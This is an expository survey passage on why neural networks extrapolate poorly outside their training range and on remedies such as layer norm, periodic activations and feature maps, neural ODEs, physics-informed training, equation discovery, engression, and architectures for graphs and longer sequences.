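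Between −6 and 6, the GELU network stayed closer to the parabola than a ReLU network did, because its tails take longer to straighten. A network of sigmoid units levelled off instead, near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Smoothness alone does not prevent large errors far from the training data, because the parabola keeps growing and the errors of both the GELU and sigmoid networks grow without bound.

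### How far the theorem reaches

Theorem 1 covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, infinite width and infinitely small training steps. Xu and colleagues measured the same pattern in networks with up to three hidden layers and between 64 and 512 units per layer. The formula for any finite ReLU network guarantees a straight tail, however the network was trained. The kernel analysis also explains how soon the tail begins and what determines its slope, but that explanation may not hold for finite networks.

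Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, stress that the equivalence with a fixed kernel breaks down at finite width. The best practical networks outperform their fixed-kernel counterparts by a wide margin, which indicates that their sensitivities change substantially during training. Pedro Domingos's formula instead lets the kernel change. It gives the output at a new input as the starting output plus a correction from each training example, which accumulates over training and is weighted at every moment by the example's current error and its kernel value with the new input. Guo and colleagues extend this formula to the random batches of examples used in practice, though their proof assumes smooth activation functions and so excludes ReLU. On their account, extrapolation fails when the new input's sensitivities contain components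 that no combination of the examples' sensitivities supplies.

The straight-line result concerns points far from the origin. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, instead places all the training data very far from the origin in one direction and considers a point near the origin. That point is also outside the training range, but there the constants b decide which units are on, and Kim derives a quadratic continuation instead of a straight one. Engineers usually centre their inputs around zero before training, which avoids this case.

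Normalization is a more common exception. A layer norm subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Far out along a ray, doubling the input roughly doubles every value in the layer, and the division cancels the doubling. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single layer norm anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps the output, averaged over random starting weights, within a fixed bound for every input. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit for ReLU and similar activation functions. In their tests with two layers of 128 units, plain ReLU networks trained on a line, a parabola and a sine wave continued the trend they had near the edge of the training range, while networks with a layer norm soon levelled off.

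Levelling off is no more correct for a parabola than continuing in a straight line, and Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that bounded predictions are not necessarily right, but levelling off can still work better on a real problem. They trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins from nine measurements, using only proteins with a surface below 20,000 square ångströms, and then tested them on larger ones. On the larger proteins, R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, was 0.50 with a layer norm and 0.31 without. On small proteins that the networks had not seen, the two scored about the same, 0.60 and 0.58.

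This limits what the GELU result implies for transformers. Rocha and colleagues present it as directly relevant to transformers, but their claim of unbounded growth covers only networks without normalization, and transformers contain normalization layers. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that, with high-dimensional inputs such as images, predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data. This constant is close to the best guess a network could make without looking at the input. Other classifiers grow more confident far from their data, as straight-line growth would lead them to do. A straight line is thus one of several ways a network can continue, and it applies most clearly to networks without normalization that predict an unbounded number from a few inputs.

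### How many pieces a curve needs

The straight pieces also matter inside the training range, because they determine how many examples a network needs to follow a curve. On a stretch from p to q, the straight line through the parabola's two end points lies above the parabola by (x − p)(q − x). This gap is largest in the middle, where it equals h²/4 for a stretch of width h = q − p. Lowering the line by h²/8 halves the largest error, leaving the line h²/8 too high in the middle and h²/8 too low at the ends. For other smooth curves, the same argument gives an error of at most h²·|f″|/16, where |f″| is the largest absolute value of the second derivative on the stretch.

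The error therefore shrinks with the square of the piece width. To stay within 0.01 of the parabola between −3 and 3, the network needs 22 pieces, each at most 0.28 wide. Reducing the error to 0.0001 takes 213 pieces. With d inputs, the counts for each input multiply, giving the ε^(−d/2) pieces from the first section, or 10^d for an error of 0.01.

Trained networks don't reach this limit. Rocha and colleagues compared 24 of them with the best possible arrangement of the same number of pieces, and each network's largest error was 1.3 to 14.9 times that of the best arrangement.

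The network needs examples to put its bends in the right places. In the x² experiment of the first section, extra examples cut the error about eightfold while the network gained only two bends. Two more bends could have reduced the error only by a factor of 1.4, or just under 2 if the error is squared, so the rest came from better placement. Rocha and colleagues infer that more data improves the network's approximation, but the function it learns is always made of straight pieces. They say this geometry is enough to explain why such networks need so much data.

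### Is this why networks need so much data?

The count is far too high if taken literally. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, which would require 10⁷⁸⁴ pieces, yet networks learn to read handwritten digits at that size from tens of thousands of examples. The usual answer is that real data occupy only a thin part of the input space. Almost any random setting of the pixels looks like static, while pictures of digits vary in far fewer ways, such as slant, thickness and size. They lie near a surface whose own dimension, the intrinsic dimension, is much lower than 784.

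*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) relates a network's error to its number of weights, N, and the intrinsic dimension of the data, d. A network with N weights can fit about N points. If those points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional surface, the spacing h between them is about N^(−1/d). The error between points is of order h², so the squared error is of order N^(−4/d). Halving the squared error therefore takes twice as many weights if d is 4, 5.7 times as many if d is 10, and about 34 million times as many if d is 100. The same spacing argument applies to the number of examples.

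With this correction the account is plausible and makes a testable claim about which tasks need large networks, but it is less certain than the word "sufficient" implies. *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling* (2023) gives a simple example in which the error does not fall at the predicted rate. The exponent also depends on how smooth the target is. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, showed that for functions with d inputs and n derivatives, a network of size about ε^(−d/n) is enough to reach error ε, apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent d/2 applies to functions with two derivatives. With six inputs and six derivatives, a size on the order of a hundred is enough for an error of 0.01, compared with a million for two derivatives.

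Depth helps as well. Layers can fold the input over on itself, so that each new layer multiplies the number of pieces. Yarotsky proved that a deep ReLU network can approximate x² to within ε with a size of order ln(1/ε). Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.000001 takes a hundred times as many pieces, but a deep network only needs to be about three times as large. These results show that suitable weights exist, though gradient descent may not find them. They also show that a network need not learn each piece separately, because the pieces of a folded function depend on each other.

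Xu and colleagues proved their theorem in the fixed-kernel regime, where the weights, and therefore the bends, hardly move during training. In Rocha and colleagues' small networks, by contrast, the data mainly serve to move the bends. Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, found both kinds of behaviour in networks with one input. Depending on how the weights are scaled and initialised, the network either behaves like a fixed smooth curve-fitting method or concentrates its bends near the examples where the fit most needs them. Both kinds of network continue in a straight line outside the training range, but they may need different amounts of data inside it.

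The essay's claim that data hunger and failed extrapolation are one problem therefore holds when the target curves and the network has only straight pieces. A unit that squares its input solves both problems because one such unit represents x² everywhere. In other cases the problems are separate. Adding a layer norm greatly changed the predictions for large proteins but barely changed the accuracy on small ones. A low intrinsic dimension reduces the number of examples needed inside the training range but makes extrapolation harder. Data on a thin surface contain no evidence about what happens off that surface. Similarly, Xu and colleagues' training sets with one input held at 0.1 contained no evidence about what happens when that input changes, and the networks went wrong when it did, even on a straight line.

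## Continuing a wave

A sine wave repeats forever, so a network that continues it as a straight line or a constant soon predicts wrong values, however well it fits the training examples. But the wave follows a simple rule, and anyone who knows its height, period and starting point can compute every later value. This makes it a good test of what happens when engineers supply a bias that the network lacks.

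*Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020) proves that, as the input moves far from zero in any direction, the output of a ReLU network approaches a straight line and the output of a tanh network approaches a constant, whatever the network's depth. The proof depends only on how the activation function behaves for very large inputs, so it also covers the many activation functions that resemble ReLU or tanh there.

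### Waves in the activation function

An obvious remedy is to build the network out of waves, but gradient descent has trouble finding the right frequency. Suppose a single unit computes sin(ωx), the target is sin x, and the examples are spread evenly from −L to L. Apart from small terms, the average squared error is

1 − sin((ω − 1)L) / ((ω − 1)L).

The error slopes down towards ω = 1 only from starting values within about 4.5/L of it. With five periods of data (L = 5π), the unit's frequency has to start between 0.71 and 1.29. A longer stretch of data makes this interval narrower. Outside it, the error has many shallow local minima, and gradient descent stops in the nearest one.

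Ziyin and colleagues proposed an activation function called Snake:

Snake(x) = x + (1/a)·sin²(ax),

where a sets the frequency. Its slope is 1 + sin(2ax), which is never negative, so the function never turns back down as a sine does. They blame that turning back for the trouble with sine units. Two Snake units can still make a pure wave, because the straight parts of Snake(x) and Snake(−x) cancel and leave (1 − cos(2ax))/a. Since sums of waves can approximate any well-behaved periodic function, Ziyin and colleagues could prove a "universal extrapolation theorem". For any such function, some wide enough Snake network comes close to it on the whole number line. As with universal approximation, training may not find that network.

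In the experiments, Snake learned the frequency of a sine wave correctly and its amplitude almost correctly. On weekly temperatures from Minamitorishima, a Pacific island, it continued the yearly cycle, while ReLU and tanh networks could not fit even the recorded temperatures. From 25 readings of one person's body temperature over ten days, Snake produced a daily cycle with a peak near 4 p.m. and a low near 4 a.m., although none of the readings was taken between midnight and 8 a.m. There were no later readings to check this against, but the cycle matches what doctors know about body temperature. The ReLU and tanh forecasts rose above 39°C.

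The last test was the Wilshire 5000, an index of the whole US stock market. Ziyin and colleagues trained on daily values from 1995 to January 2020 and tested on the following four months. Snake had the lowest error (0.0089, against 0.0113 for ReLU) and was the only method to forecast a decline. It forecast that the decline would last until early 2022, but the market passed its old peak later in 2020 and rose through most of 2021. Market declines don't recur on a fixed schedule, so a network with a periodic bias can forecast a few months accurately and still get the longer trend wrong.

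Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, tested Snake on a wider set of repeating signals, including square waves, sawtooths and combinations of them. The networks trained on ten periods and then had to predict five more on either side. On signals scaled to lie between −1 and 1, Snake's average squared error was 0.375 with a fixed frequency and 0.391 with a learnable one. Plain sine units did better, at 0.209. Training often increased Snake's *a* instead of finding the period. Snake's ripple has height 1/*a*, so when *a* is large the unit is almost a straight line, and the network can fit the examples much as a ReLU network would.

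Two other methods did much better. A recurrent network called a GRU, which predicted each value from the seven before it, had an error of 0.071. It never received x at all, only recent heights of the signal, and these stay between −1 and 1 however far the signal runs. When Belcak and Wattenhofer gave a GRU the time directly, it failed to extrapolate. The best method, at 0.046, was a population of small ReLU networks that each guessed a period p and received the remainder of x divided by p. The networks that fitted best supplied the next round of guesses. (The guesses started from the interval between 0.5 and 1, which contained every true period, so this method had some help.)

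A more general proposal is to vary the network's building blocks without choosing a wave in advance. In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) summed sigmoid networks of different depths and cut the error on a sine from 1.172 to 0.082. But a sum of sigmoid networks must still level off, so the gain can last only a limited distance beyond the training range. On electricity data, the gain shrank from 23% at the shortest forecast horizon to 1% at the longest.

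### Two curves that agree on the window

Whatever the network, the examples cannot show that a curve is a wave if they cover only one period. Aguilar and colleagues illustrate this with the polynomial

x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!,

the start of the Taylor series for sin x. Between −π and π it stays within 0.007 of the sine. At 2π the sine is back at 0 and the polynomial has reached 11.9; at 3π it is near 796.

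By Aguilar and colleagues' bound from the first section, n examples with noise σ can tell them apart with reliability of at most Φ(√n·ε / 2σ), where ε is the typical difference between them. If the examples are spread evenly, ε is about 0.00145. With noise of 0.1, a thousand examples then allow at most 59% reliability, and 95% takes more than 50,000.

The proof starts with fixed inputs. The n outputs then form a point in n-dimensional space, which the noise scatters around one of two centres, one for each candidate curve. No test beats choosing the nearer centre, which is right with probability Φ(S/2σ), where S is the distance between the centres. S² is the sum of the squared differences between the curves at the n inputs. Its average is nε², or less if ε is only an upper limit. With v = S², Φ(√v/2σ) rises ever more slowly as v grows, so averaging over random inputs cannot raise the probability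 above its value at v = nε².

The bound matters only when noise dominates. Without noise it allows perfect reliability, and Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that it does not limit their own demonstrations, which have little or no noise. A single exact example near x = π would separate the sine from the polynomial. Ordinary model selection can still go wrong. In 300 trials on data from a sine, cross-validation picked a polynomial 56 times when choosing between wave features, polynomials of degree 7 and 9, and raw x.

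They recommend holding back a strip at the edge of the window and choosing the candidate that predicts it best. If two candidates' predictions diverge at a rate r past the edge of the remaining data, a strip of width √3·ε/r is enough for their typical difference to reach ε. This method picked the wave features in all 300 trials. It works only if the right candidate is on the list, and it cannot distinguish candidates whose predictions differ only beyond the strip.

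### Wrapping the line onto a circle

In the central experiment, Aguilar and colleagues kept the data and the network fixed and changed only the form of the input. They trained an MLP with five layers of 256 tanh units on sin x between −π and π, and tested it between π and 3π. One copy received x, and the other received the feature map (sin x, cos x). Both had an average error of 0.3% on the training range.

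They ran the same comparison on two pretrained models without changing any weights. TabPFN predicts a column of a table from a few example rows, and TimesFM forecasts time series. The errors below are for the test region and are given as a percentage of the average size of the true values, so a model that always predicted 0 would have an error of 100%.

| Model | Input x | Input (sin x, cos x) |
|---|---|---|
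| MLP | 155.9% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | 226.2% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | 8.9% | 1.0% |

The pair (sin x, cos x) is the point at angle x on a circle of radius 1, and adding 2π to x leads back to the same point. For example, x = 7.5 and x = 1.217 give the same pair, so the network has to give the same output for both. The training window covers the circle exactly once. Every test point therefore lands on a part of the circle where the network has had examples, so extrapolation in x becomes interpolation in the new coordinates. Belcak and Wattenhofer's best method uses the remainder of x divided by p, which has the same effect.

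When the target is sin x, an input of sin x already supplies the answer, and a linear model needs only two exact examples to learn it. But the map fixes only the period, and it also works for targets with other shapes. In another experiment, Aguilar and colleagues trained sequence models to label each position, with labels from a random table that repeated every P positions. With a position code made from the sine and cosine of 2πt/P, the error past the training length was at most 0.2%. With the usual sinusoidal position code, which mixes many fixed frequencies, it was 98% to 99%, about the same as guessing. This held for a transformer and for two architectures of a different type. Codes with learnable frequencies could have represented the right frequency, but training did not reliably find it.

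TimesFM differs in that it did fairly well on raw x. Pretraining on many time series seems to have biased it toward waves, much as the commenters on lsusr's essay would predict. But the bias was too strong. When its examples came from the Taylor polynomial, it still continued them as a sine, with an error of 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial.

When the frequency in the map was 10% off, the error outside the window rose from 0.008 to 0.258, which was still better than the 0.554 of a network with no map. The error inside the window did not reveal the mistake, since it was slightly lower with the wrong frequency (0.004) than with the right one (0.008). A partly correct map can be worse than no map. In a task with four interacting periodic inputs, a map that covered only some of them gave errors of 0.50 to 0.60, compared with 0.35 for no map.

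The inductive bias of mapping each periodic input onto a circle fixes extrapolation, but the network still needs many examples. With d periodic inputs, the examples must cover combinations of positions on d circles. Aguilar and colleagues found that the network needs about 4^d examples, which is 4,096 for six inputs.

### When the right coordinates are not enough

A transformation of the data can be useful even if it doesn't bring points outside the training range back inside it. In the first section's comparison of x² with 4^(x−1), a straight line fitted to the logarithms of x and y continued x² from [1, 2] out to 10 with an error of 3.2%. Given the same logarithms, an MLP had an error of 83.3% and TabPFN 85.4%, about the same as on the original numbers.

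Taking logarithms turns the training range into 0 to 0.69 and the test range into 0.69 to 2.30. The test points are now nearer but still outside the training range, so the model has to continue the line. A linear model continues the line for every input. TabPFN's predictions stayed within the range of outputs it was given, and the MLP did not make use of the line its examples now formed.

The same thing happened with real planets. Kepler's third law relates a planet's orbital period to its distance from the star and the star's mass, and is linear in their logarithms. Aguilar and colleagues fitted models to 1,881 planets that orbit closer than half the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and tested them on 481 farther out. Linear regression on the logarithms recovered exponents of 1.493 and −0.493, close to the law's 1.5 and −0.5, and its error was 3.8%. The MLP had an error of 79.0% on raw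 inputs and 60.9% on logarithms. The right coordinates therefore have to be paired with a model that uses them, unless they put every test input within the training range, as the circle does.

### Learning the rate of change

lsusr's essay proposed neural ordinary differential equations as a better extrapolator. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, train a network f to give the rate of change of a hidden state z:

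dz/dt = f(z).

A numerical solver starts from an initial state, adds up the changes, and can run as far forward as one likes. This assumes that the current state determines how the state changes next, by a law that stays the same over time.

A wave needs a state of at least two numbers. If z is a single number, f assigns one direction of movement to each value, so z can never turn back. With two numbers, the equations du/dt = v and dv/dt = −u are enough. Starting from (0, 1), their solution is u = sin t and v = cos t, which goes round the circle forever. A network trained to represent an equation of this kind can therefore learn the coordinates that Aguilar and colleagues supplied by hand. Time is no longer an input, and at later times the state returns to values the network has already received.

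Chen and colleagues tested this on 1,000 noisy spirals, half of them clockwise. Given 30 scattered points from a spiral, their model predicted 100 points that extended beyond the training times with a typical error of 0.164, compared with 0.394 for a recurrent network. The gap was much smaller when all 100 points were available, with errors of 0.135 and 0.181.

But a spiral, unlike a wave, does not return to its old states. It winds towards or away from its centre, and f is an ordinary network that can be wrong at states no training spiral reached. *Generative time series models using Neural ODE in Variational Autoencoders* (2022) repeated the experiment and could not extend the spirals as far towards the centre as Chen and colleagues had. When the solver ran far outside the trained time span, the curves deviated drastically from the true ones.

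Repeating signals suit the method better. In *Latent ODEs for Irregularly-Sampled Time Series* (2019), a model learned to predict the second half of a time interval from 20 points in the first half, and then continued the repeating pattern far beyond the interval. It did so with a new component for inferring the starting state, but not with Chen and colleagues' original one. Assuming that the law doesn't change over time helps, but the model still has to infer the starting state correctly, and any error in the learned law builds up as the solver runs. If the real law does change with time, the assumption is false.

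### An equation in the training error

Sometimes scientists already know the equation. Physics-informed neural networks use it during training. The network takes a position x and a time t and returns an estimate u(x, t), say of temperature. Its training error has two parts,

α·(error on known starting and boundary values) + β·(average squared violation of the equation),

where the second part uses the network's own rates of change at thousands of sample points. Nobody needs to measure u at those points, because the equation alone determines the violation.

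A network trained to satisfy a physical law can still extrapolate badly. In *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong (2023) trained networks on four equations for times up to 0.5 and tested them up to 1. All four fitted the training period with essentially no error, and in all four the error grew exponentially after it. Predictions nevertheless remained almost perfect for two equations describing diffusion, the spreading out of heat or a chemical. They became much less accurate for the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow, and the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes materials separating into phases. Once a network fitted the training period, extra layers, units, sample points or training time made no difference to its extrapolation.

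This happens because the equation appears only in the training error, which is evaluated only at sample points inside the training period. After t = 0.5 nothing enforces the equation, and the model is just an MLP with time as a raw input. A neural differential equation instead applies its law at every step of the prediction.

Fesser and colleagues found that extrapolation depends on how the mix of frequencies in an equation's solution changes over time. Any solution can be written as a sum of waves in space. Networks extrapolated better on the two diffusion problems, where the waves shrink over time but their proportions stay the same. In the Burgers and Allen–Cahn solutions the proportions change, and the networks failed to predict the change. High frequencies alone did not cause the failure, since networks extrapolated well on artificial solutions with many frequencies in fixed proportions.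 Training first on a wider family of related equations cut the error by up to 82%, even when that training did not reach the later times.

Users could also place sample points in the later period, since these need no measurements. This is a good practical solution when the final time is known in advance, but it works by extending the training range.

### A short list of terms

Equation discovery requires less prior knowledge. In SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz introduced in 2016, the user lists candidate terms such as 1, x, x² and sin x, and the method looks for a combination of a few of them that fits the data. It assumes that the true formula is short and that its terms are on the list.

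SINDy gave the most extreme results in Aguilar and colleagues' wave experiment, both good and bad. With (sin x, cos x) as inputs, its error outside the window was 0.0%. With raw x, it could use only powers of x, and although it fitted the sine perfectly inside the window, its error outside was above 9,999%. Its continuation was closer to the Taylor polynomial than to the sine. When the data came from that polynomial, raw x was the right choice and the error outside was again 0.0%. The MLP's error on the sine was much smaller, at 156%, because a tanh network levels off outside the window, whereas a ninth power keeps growing.

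Georg Martius and Christoph Lampert's equation learner puts the list inside a neural network. *Neural Status Registers* (2020) describes it as able to extrapolate to unseen regions, and one example in this line of work is swinging up a pendulum. Like SINDy, the equation learner assumes that the list contains the functions needed to describe the system.

A short list can pay off in less tidy settings than a sine. Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026), in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, trained models on one side of a phase transition, such as the temperature at which a metal becomes magnetic, and asked for predictions on the other. In Lev Landau's theory the free energy of a magnet with magnetization m at temperature T is roughly

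α·(T − T_c)·m² + β·m⁴,

where T_c is the critical temperature. Above T_c this curve has one valley, at m = 0. Below T_c the first coefficient is negative and there are two valleys, which means that the metal magnetizes. Someone who saw only hot metal would never have seen two valleys. But a polynomial fitted to the hot side captures how the first coefficient falls with temperature, and the same trend takes it through zero.

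Polynomial regression had an average error of 7.8% on the unseen side (as a share of the spread in the true values) and estimated the critical temperature to within 4.7%. An MLP had errors of 28.8% and 15.7%. Polynomials and two related methods beat the MLP on four of five transitions, including one with experimental data from a superconductor. Networks with sine units, Fourier features or physical equations in the training error also failed to recover the new phase, as sine units don't help when the pattern is not a wave.

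The fifth transition was in a fluid heated from below, where the MLP had the lowest error, 9.8% against 11.2% for the polynomial. On the side of the transition that Wei and colleagues tested, the temperature profile does not depend on the strength of heating. Their tanh network levels off by default, so its predictions there were nearly constant too, though it still located the transition less accurately than the other methods. The list of terms contains the exact solution only for the magnet. In the other cases the polynomial was an approximation that proved good enough, but this could not have been certain beforehand.

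### Noise that reaches past the edge

All these methods assume something about the shape of the curve or the law behind it. Engression, a method from Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, mainly assumes something about the noise. Most models add noise to the output: Y = g(X) + η. Engression adds it to the input,

Y = g(X + η),

and requires g to be strictly monotone, so that it always rises or always falls.

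Suppose g(x) = x², the training inputs run from 1 to 3, and noise between −1 and 1, with a median of 0, is added to x before g is applied. The median output at each x is x², and the highest output is (x + 1)². Between x = 1 and x = 2, the curve of highest outputs rises from 4 to 9, exactly as the median curve does between 2 and 3. So the highest curve is the median curve shifted left by 1. Between x = 2 and x = 3, the highest curve therefore gives the values of g from 3 to 4, beyond any training input. Larger noise would extend this range farther.

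When the noise is in the output, the highest curve is x² + 1, which gives no information about the function beyond x = 3. *Progression* (2024) explains that, in this case, the outputs at a given x carry information about the function only at that x.

A learner has to fit the full distribution of outputs to use the hint, because the hint is lost in an average. The engression network receives random numbers along with x and generates sample outputs. Training minimizes the average distance between samples and real outputs, minus half the average distance between pairs of samples. The subtraction keeps the samples from collapsing onto a single value. Shen and Meinshausen proved that this method identifies a monotone g outside the training range, while fitting only the mean or a single quantile does not.

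If the noise is really in the output, their analysis of quadratic models shows that engression falls back to a straight line, a much milder failure than SINDy's. The method has trouble when several inputs appear together for the first time, as in predicting the effect of two drugs from trials of each alone. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026) extend engression to this case in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*. They also note that the original software does not enforce all the assumptions in the proofs, so a user who relies on the guarantee has to check monotonicity separately.

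A sine fails that check. Near the top of a wave, noise in the input spreads points down both sides of the peak, so the highest output stays at 1 over a range of x and no longer reveals a shift in x. Engression's guarantee therefore does not cover a sine, even when the noise is in the input.

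## Larger graphs and longer sums

A rule for adding numbers works for two digits or two thousand digits, and a rule for finding the shortest route works on a map of any size. A network that learns such a rule from small examples has to extrapolate on larger inputs, even if every part of those inputs looks familiar. Researchers use the term "length generalization" for success on sequences, such as sentences or strings of digits, that are longer than any in training.

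An MLP has a fixed number of input units, so it cannot accept a bigger input. Graph networks and transformers can, because they apply the same small network to every part of the input and then combine the results. How they combine the results strongly affects extrapolation.

### Shortest paths

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with edges that join some of them. If every edge has a length, one can ask how far each node is from a given starting node. The Bellman-Ford algorithm, which Richard Bellman published in 1958, answers this in rounds. In round k it computes

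d[k][u] = the minimum, over all neighbours v of u, of d[k−1][v] + w(v, u),

where w(v, u) is the length of the edge from v to u, and d[k][u] is the shortest distance from the start to u in at most k steps. (For this to work, u counts as its own neighbour, at distance 0.) Suppose u has two other neighbours, which are 3 and 7 away from the start, and both edges to u have length 2. The candidates are then 5 and 9, and the minimum is 5.

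A graph neural network has the same structure. Each node holds a list of numbers, h, and in every round the network computes

h[k][u] = the minimum, over all neighbours v of u, of MLP(h[k−1][u], h[k−1][v], w(v, u)).

This matches Bellman-Ford if the MLP learns to add h[k−1][v] and w(v, u). Addition is a linear rule, and by the theorem on linear targets a ReLU network can continue such a rule correctly if its examples cover all directions. (Distances are never negative, so the examples cannot surround the origin. But the test inputs lie in the same directions as the examples, which should be enough here.)

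Most graph networks add up the MLP's outputs instead of taking the minimum. In the example, adding the candidates 5 and 9 gives 14 instead of 5. No function f applied to each candidate makes the sum always equal the minimum. When both candidates equal a, f(a) has to be a/2, but then 5 and 9 give 7. The network can get closer with curved functions. If the MLP returns e^(−x) for each candidate x, and the MLP in the next round takes minus the logarithm of the sum, the result is 4.98. This works inside the training range, but the ReLU networks have to learn an exponential and a logarithm, and they extend both as straight lines outside that range.

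Xu and colleagues turned this into a general hypothesis, linear algorithmic alignment. It applies to a network with several MLP modules that would compute the target if each module were a suitable linear function. The hypothesis is that gradient descent can then learn the target everywhere from some training set confined to part of the input space. The modules can also learn nonlinear functions for interpolation, but for extrapolation the designer has to build the nonlinearities into the architecture or the input, as the NALU does with its logarithms.

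In tests on graphs with new sizes, structures, edge lengths and node features, networks that took minimums extrapolated better on shortest paths than networks that took sums. The difference was smaller inside the training range.

### What the training graphs must contain

Even a network with the right architecture extrapolates poorly if its training graphs are too uniform. On shortest paths, extrapolation error was lowest when the training graphs had medium density and rose when they were very sparse or very dense. Xu and colleagues suspect that networks trained on these extremes learn degenerate solutions.

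They proved a more exact condition for a simpler task, finding the largest degree in a graph. (The degree of a node is the number of edges that meet there.) Their network adds up over each node's neighbours and then takes the maximum over all nodes. For each training graph, write down four numbers:

(g, g′, g·N, g′·N′),

where g is the largest degree, g′ the smallest, and N and N′ are the numbers of nodes that have them. Theorem 3 assumes that all nodes have the same features and that the network has one layer and trains in the fixed-kernel regime. If the lists from all the training graphs together span four dimensions, the network learns the largest degree for every graph. A network that takes a sum over the nodes at the end does not extrapolate well on this task, whatever the training graphs.

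A training set of rings violates the condition. Every node in a ring has degree 2, so a ring with n nodes gives (2, 2, 2n, 2n). Because the first two entries are always equal, as are the last two, the lists span only two dimensions. In the experiments, errors were higher after training on rings, ladders and graphs in which every node has degree 4. Training on trees and on general random graphs worked well. Training on complete graphs, in which every node connects to every other, also worked well even though their lists span only two dimensions, so the condition is sufficient but apparently not necessary.

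### Putting gravity in the input

The third task was to predict how several objects move under each other's gravity. The network receives each object's mass, position and velocity, and predicts its velocity a moment later, which is approximately

v_u + dt · C · the sum, over all other objects v, of m_v · (x_v − x_u) / |x_v − x_u|³.

Summing over the objects is correct here, but each term in the sum is nonlinear. A network given the raw masses and positions did not extrapolate well to new masses or distances. Xu and colleagues then computed each pair's term, m_v · (x_v − x_u) / |x_v − x_u|³, and supplied it as a feature of the edge between the two objects. This added no information, but the MLPs then had only linear functions to learn, and extrapolation improved.

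That term is Newton's law of gravity without the constant, so supplying it gives the network most of the answer, much as supplying sin x would for a network that has to learn a sine wave. Xu and colleagues say that, in general, finding the right nonlinear functions for their method takes domain knowledge or an extensive search over models.

### Longer commands and longer strings

One of the best-known tests of length generalization uses SCAN, a dataset that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). SCAN pairs 20,910 commands in simplified English with the actions that carry them out. For example, "jump left" means a left turn and then a jump, while "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" takes 25 actions.

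When Lake and Baroni split the commands at random, recurrent networks learned them easily. The best one carried out 99.8% of the held-out commands correctly, and a network trained on only 4% of the commands reached about 93%. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on the 16,990 commands that take at most 22 actions and tested them on the 3,920 that take 24 to 48. The best accuracy was 20.8%, almost all of it from the test commands that take the fewest actions.

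Some of the errors came from the networks ending their output at the wrong point. When the researchers supplied the correct number of actions, accuracy rose to 60.2%, but it still fell from about 96% on commands with 24 actions to 23% on those with 48. Lake and Baroni suggest that the inability to combine known parts systematically may partly explain why networks need so much data. Their results are mixed on this, because the networks needed fairly few examples to fill gaps between known commands but did not learn to handle longer ones from 16,990 examples.

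Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, looked for a pattern in which tasks neural networks generalize on. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks and tested them on longer sequences. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks tasks by the memory they require. A regular task, such as tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd, needs only a fixed set of states. Reversing a string needs a stack, a pile in which only the top item is accessible. Binary addition, as they classify it, needs a tape that the machine can read and write anywhere.

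Plain recurrent networks and transformers failed to generalize beyond regular tasks. LSTMs also generalized on tasks that need a counter, and only networks with a built-in stack or tape generalized on harder tasks. For some architectures, large amounts of data and training time did not improve generalization, although the models fitted the training sequences perfectly. This supports lsusr's claim that more data does not help a network extrapolate beyond its training range, at least for these tasks.

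The ranking fits recurrent networks better than transformers. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers on strings of up to 32 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 256. The transformers generalized on majority (are there more 1s than 0s?), which needs a counter, but failed on parity (is the number of 1s odd?), which needs only two states.

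### How a transformer keeps track of position

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or digits. In an attention head, every token produces a query, a key and a value, each of them a list of numbers. To update one token, the head multiplies its query with another token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score s. It then gives each token t the weight

exp(s_t) / (the sum of exp(s) over all tokens),

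and returns the average of the values with these weights. This step, called softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1.

None of this depends on the order of the tokens, so designers usually add position information. The simplest way is to learn a separate list of numbers for each position and add it to the token there. If no training sequence has more than 16 tokens, training never uses the list for position 17. That list keeps its random starting values, like the weights from the tenth input unit in Marcus's copying network, or shrinks towards zero if training includes a penalty on large weights.

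Rotary position embedding (RoPE), now standard in large language models, encodes distances instead. It treats each query and key as a set of number pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a pair turns by 30° per position, a query at position 10 turns by 300° and a key at position 7 by 210°, a difference of 90°. The difference is also 90° at positions 1,010 and 1,007. A head that has learned to attend three places back can therefore do so anywhere in the sequence. ALiBi, another relative encoding, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance, which favours nearby tokens.

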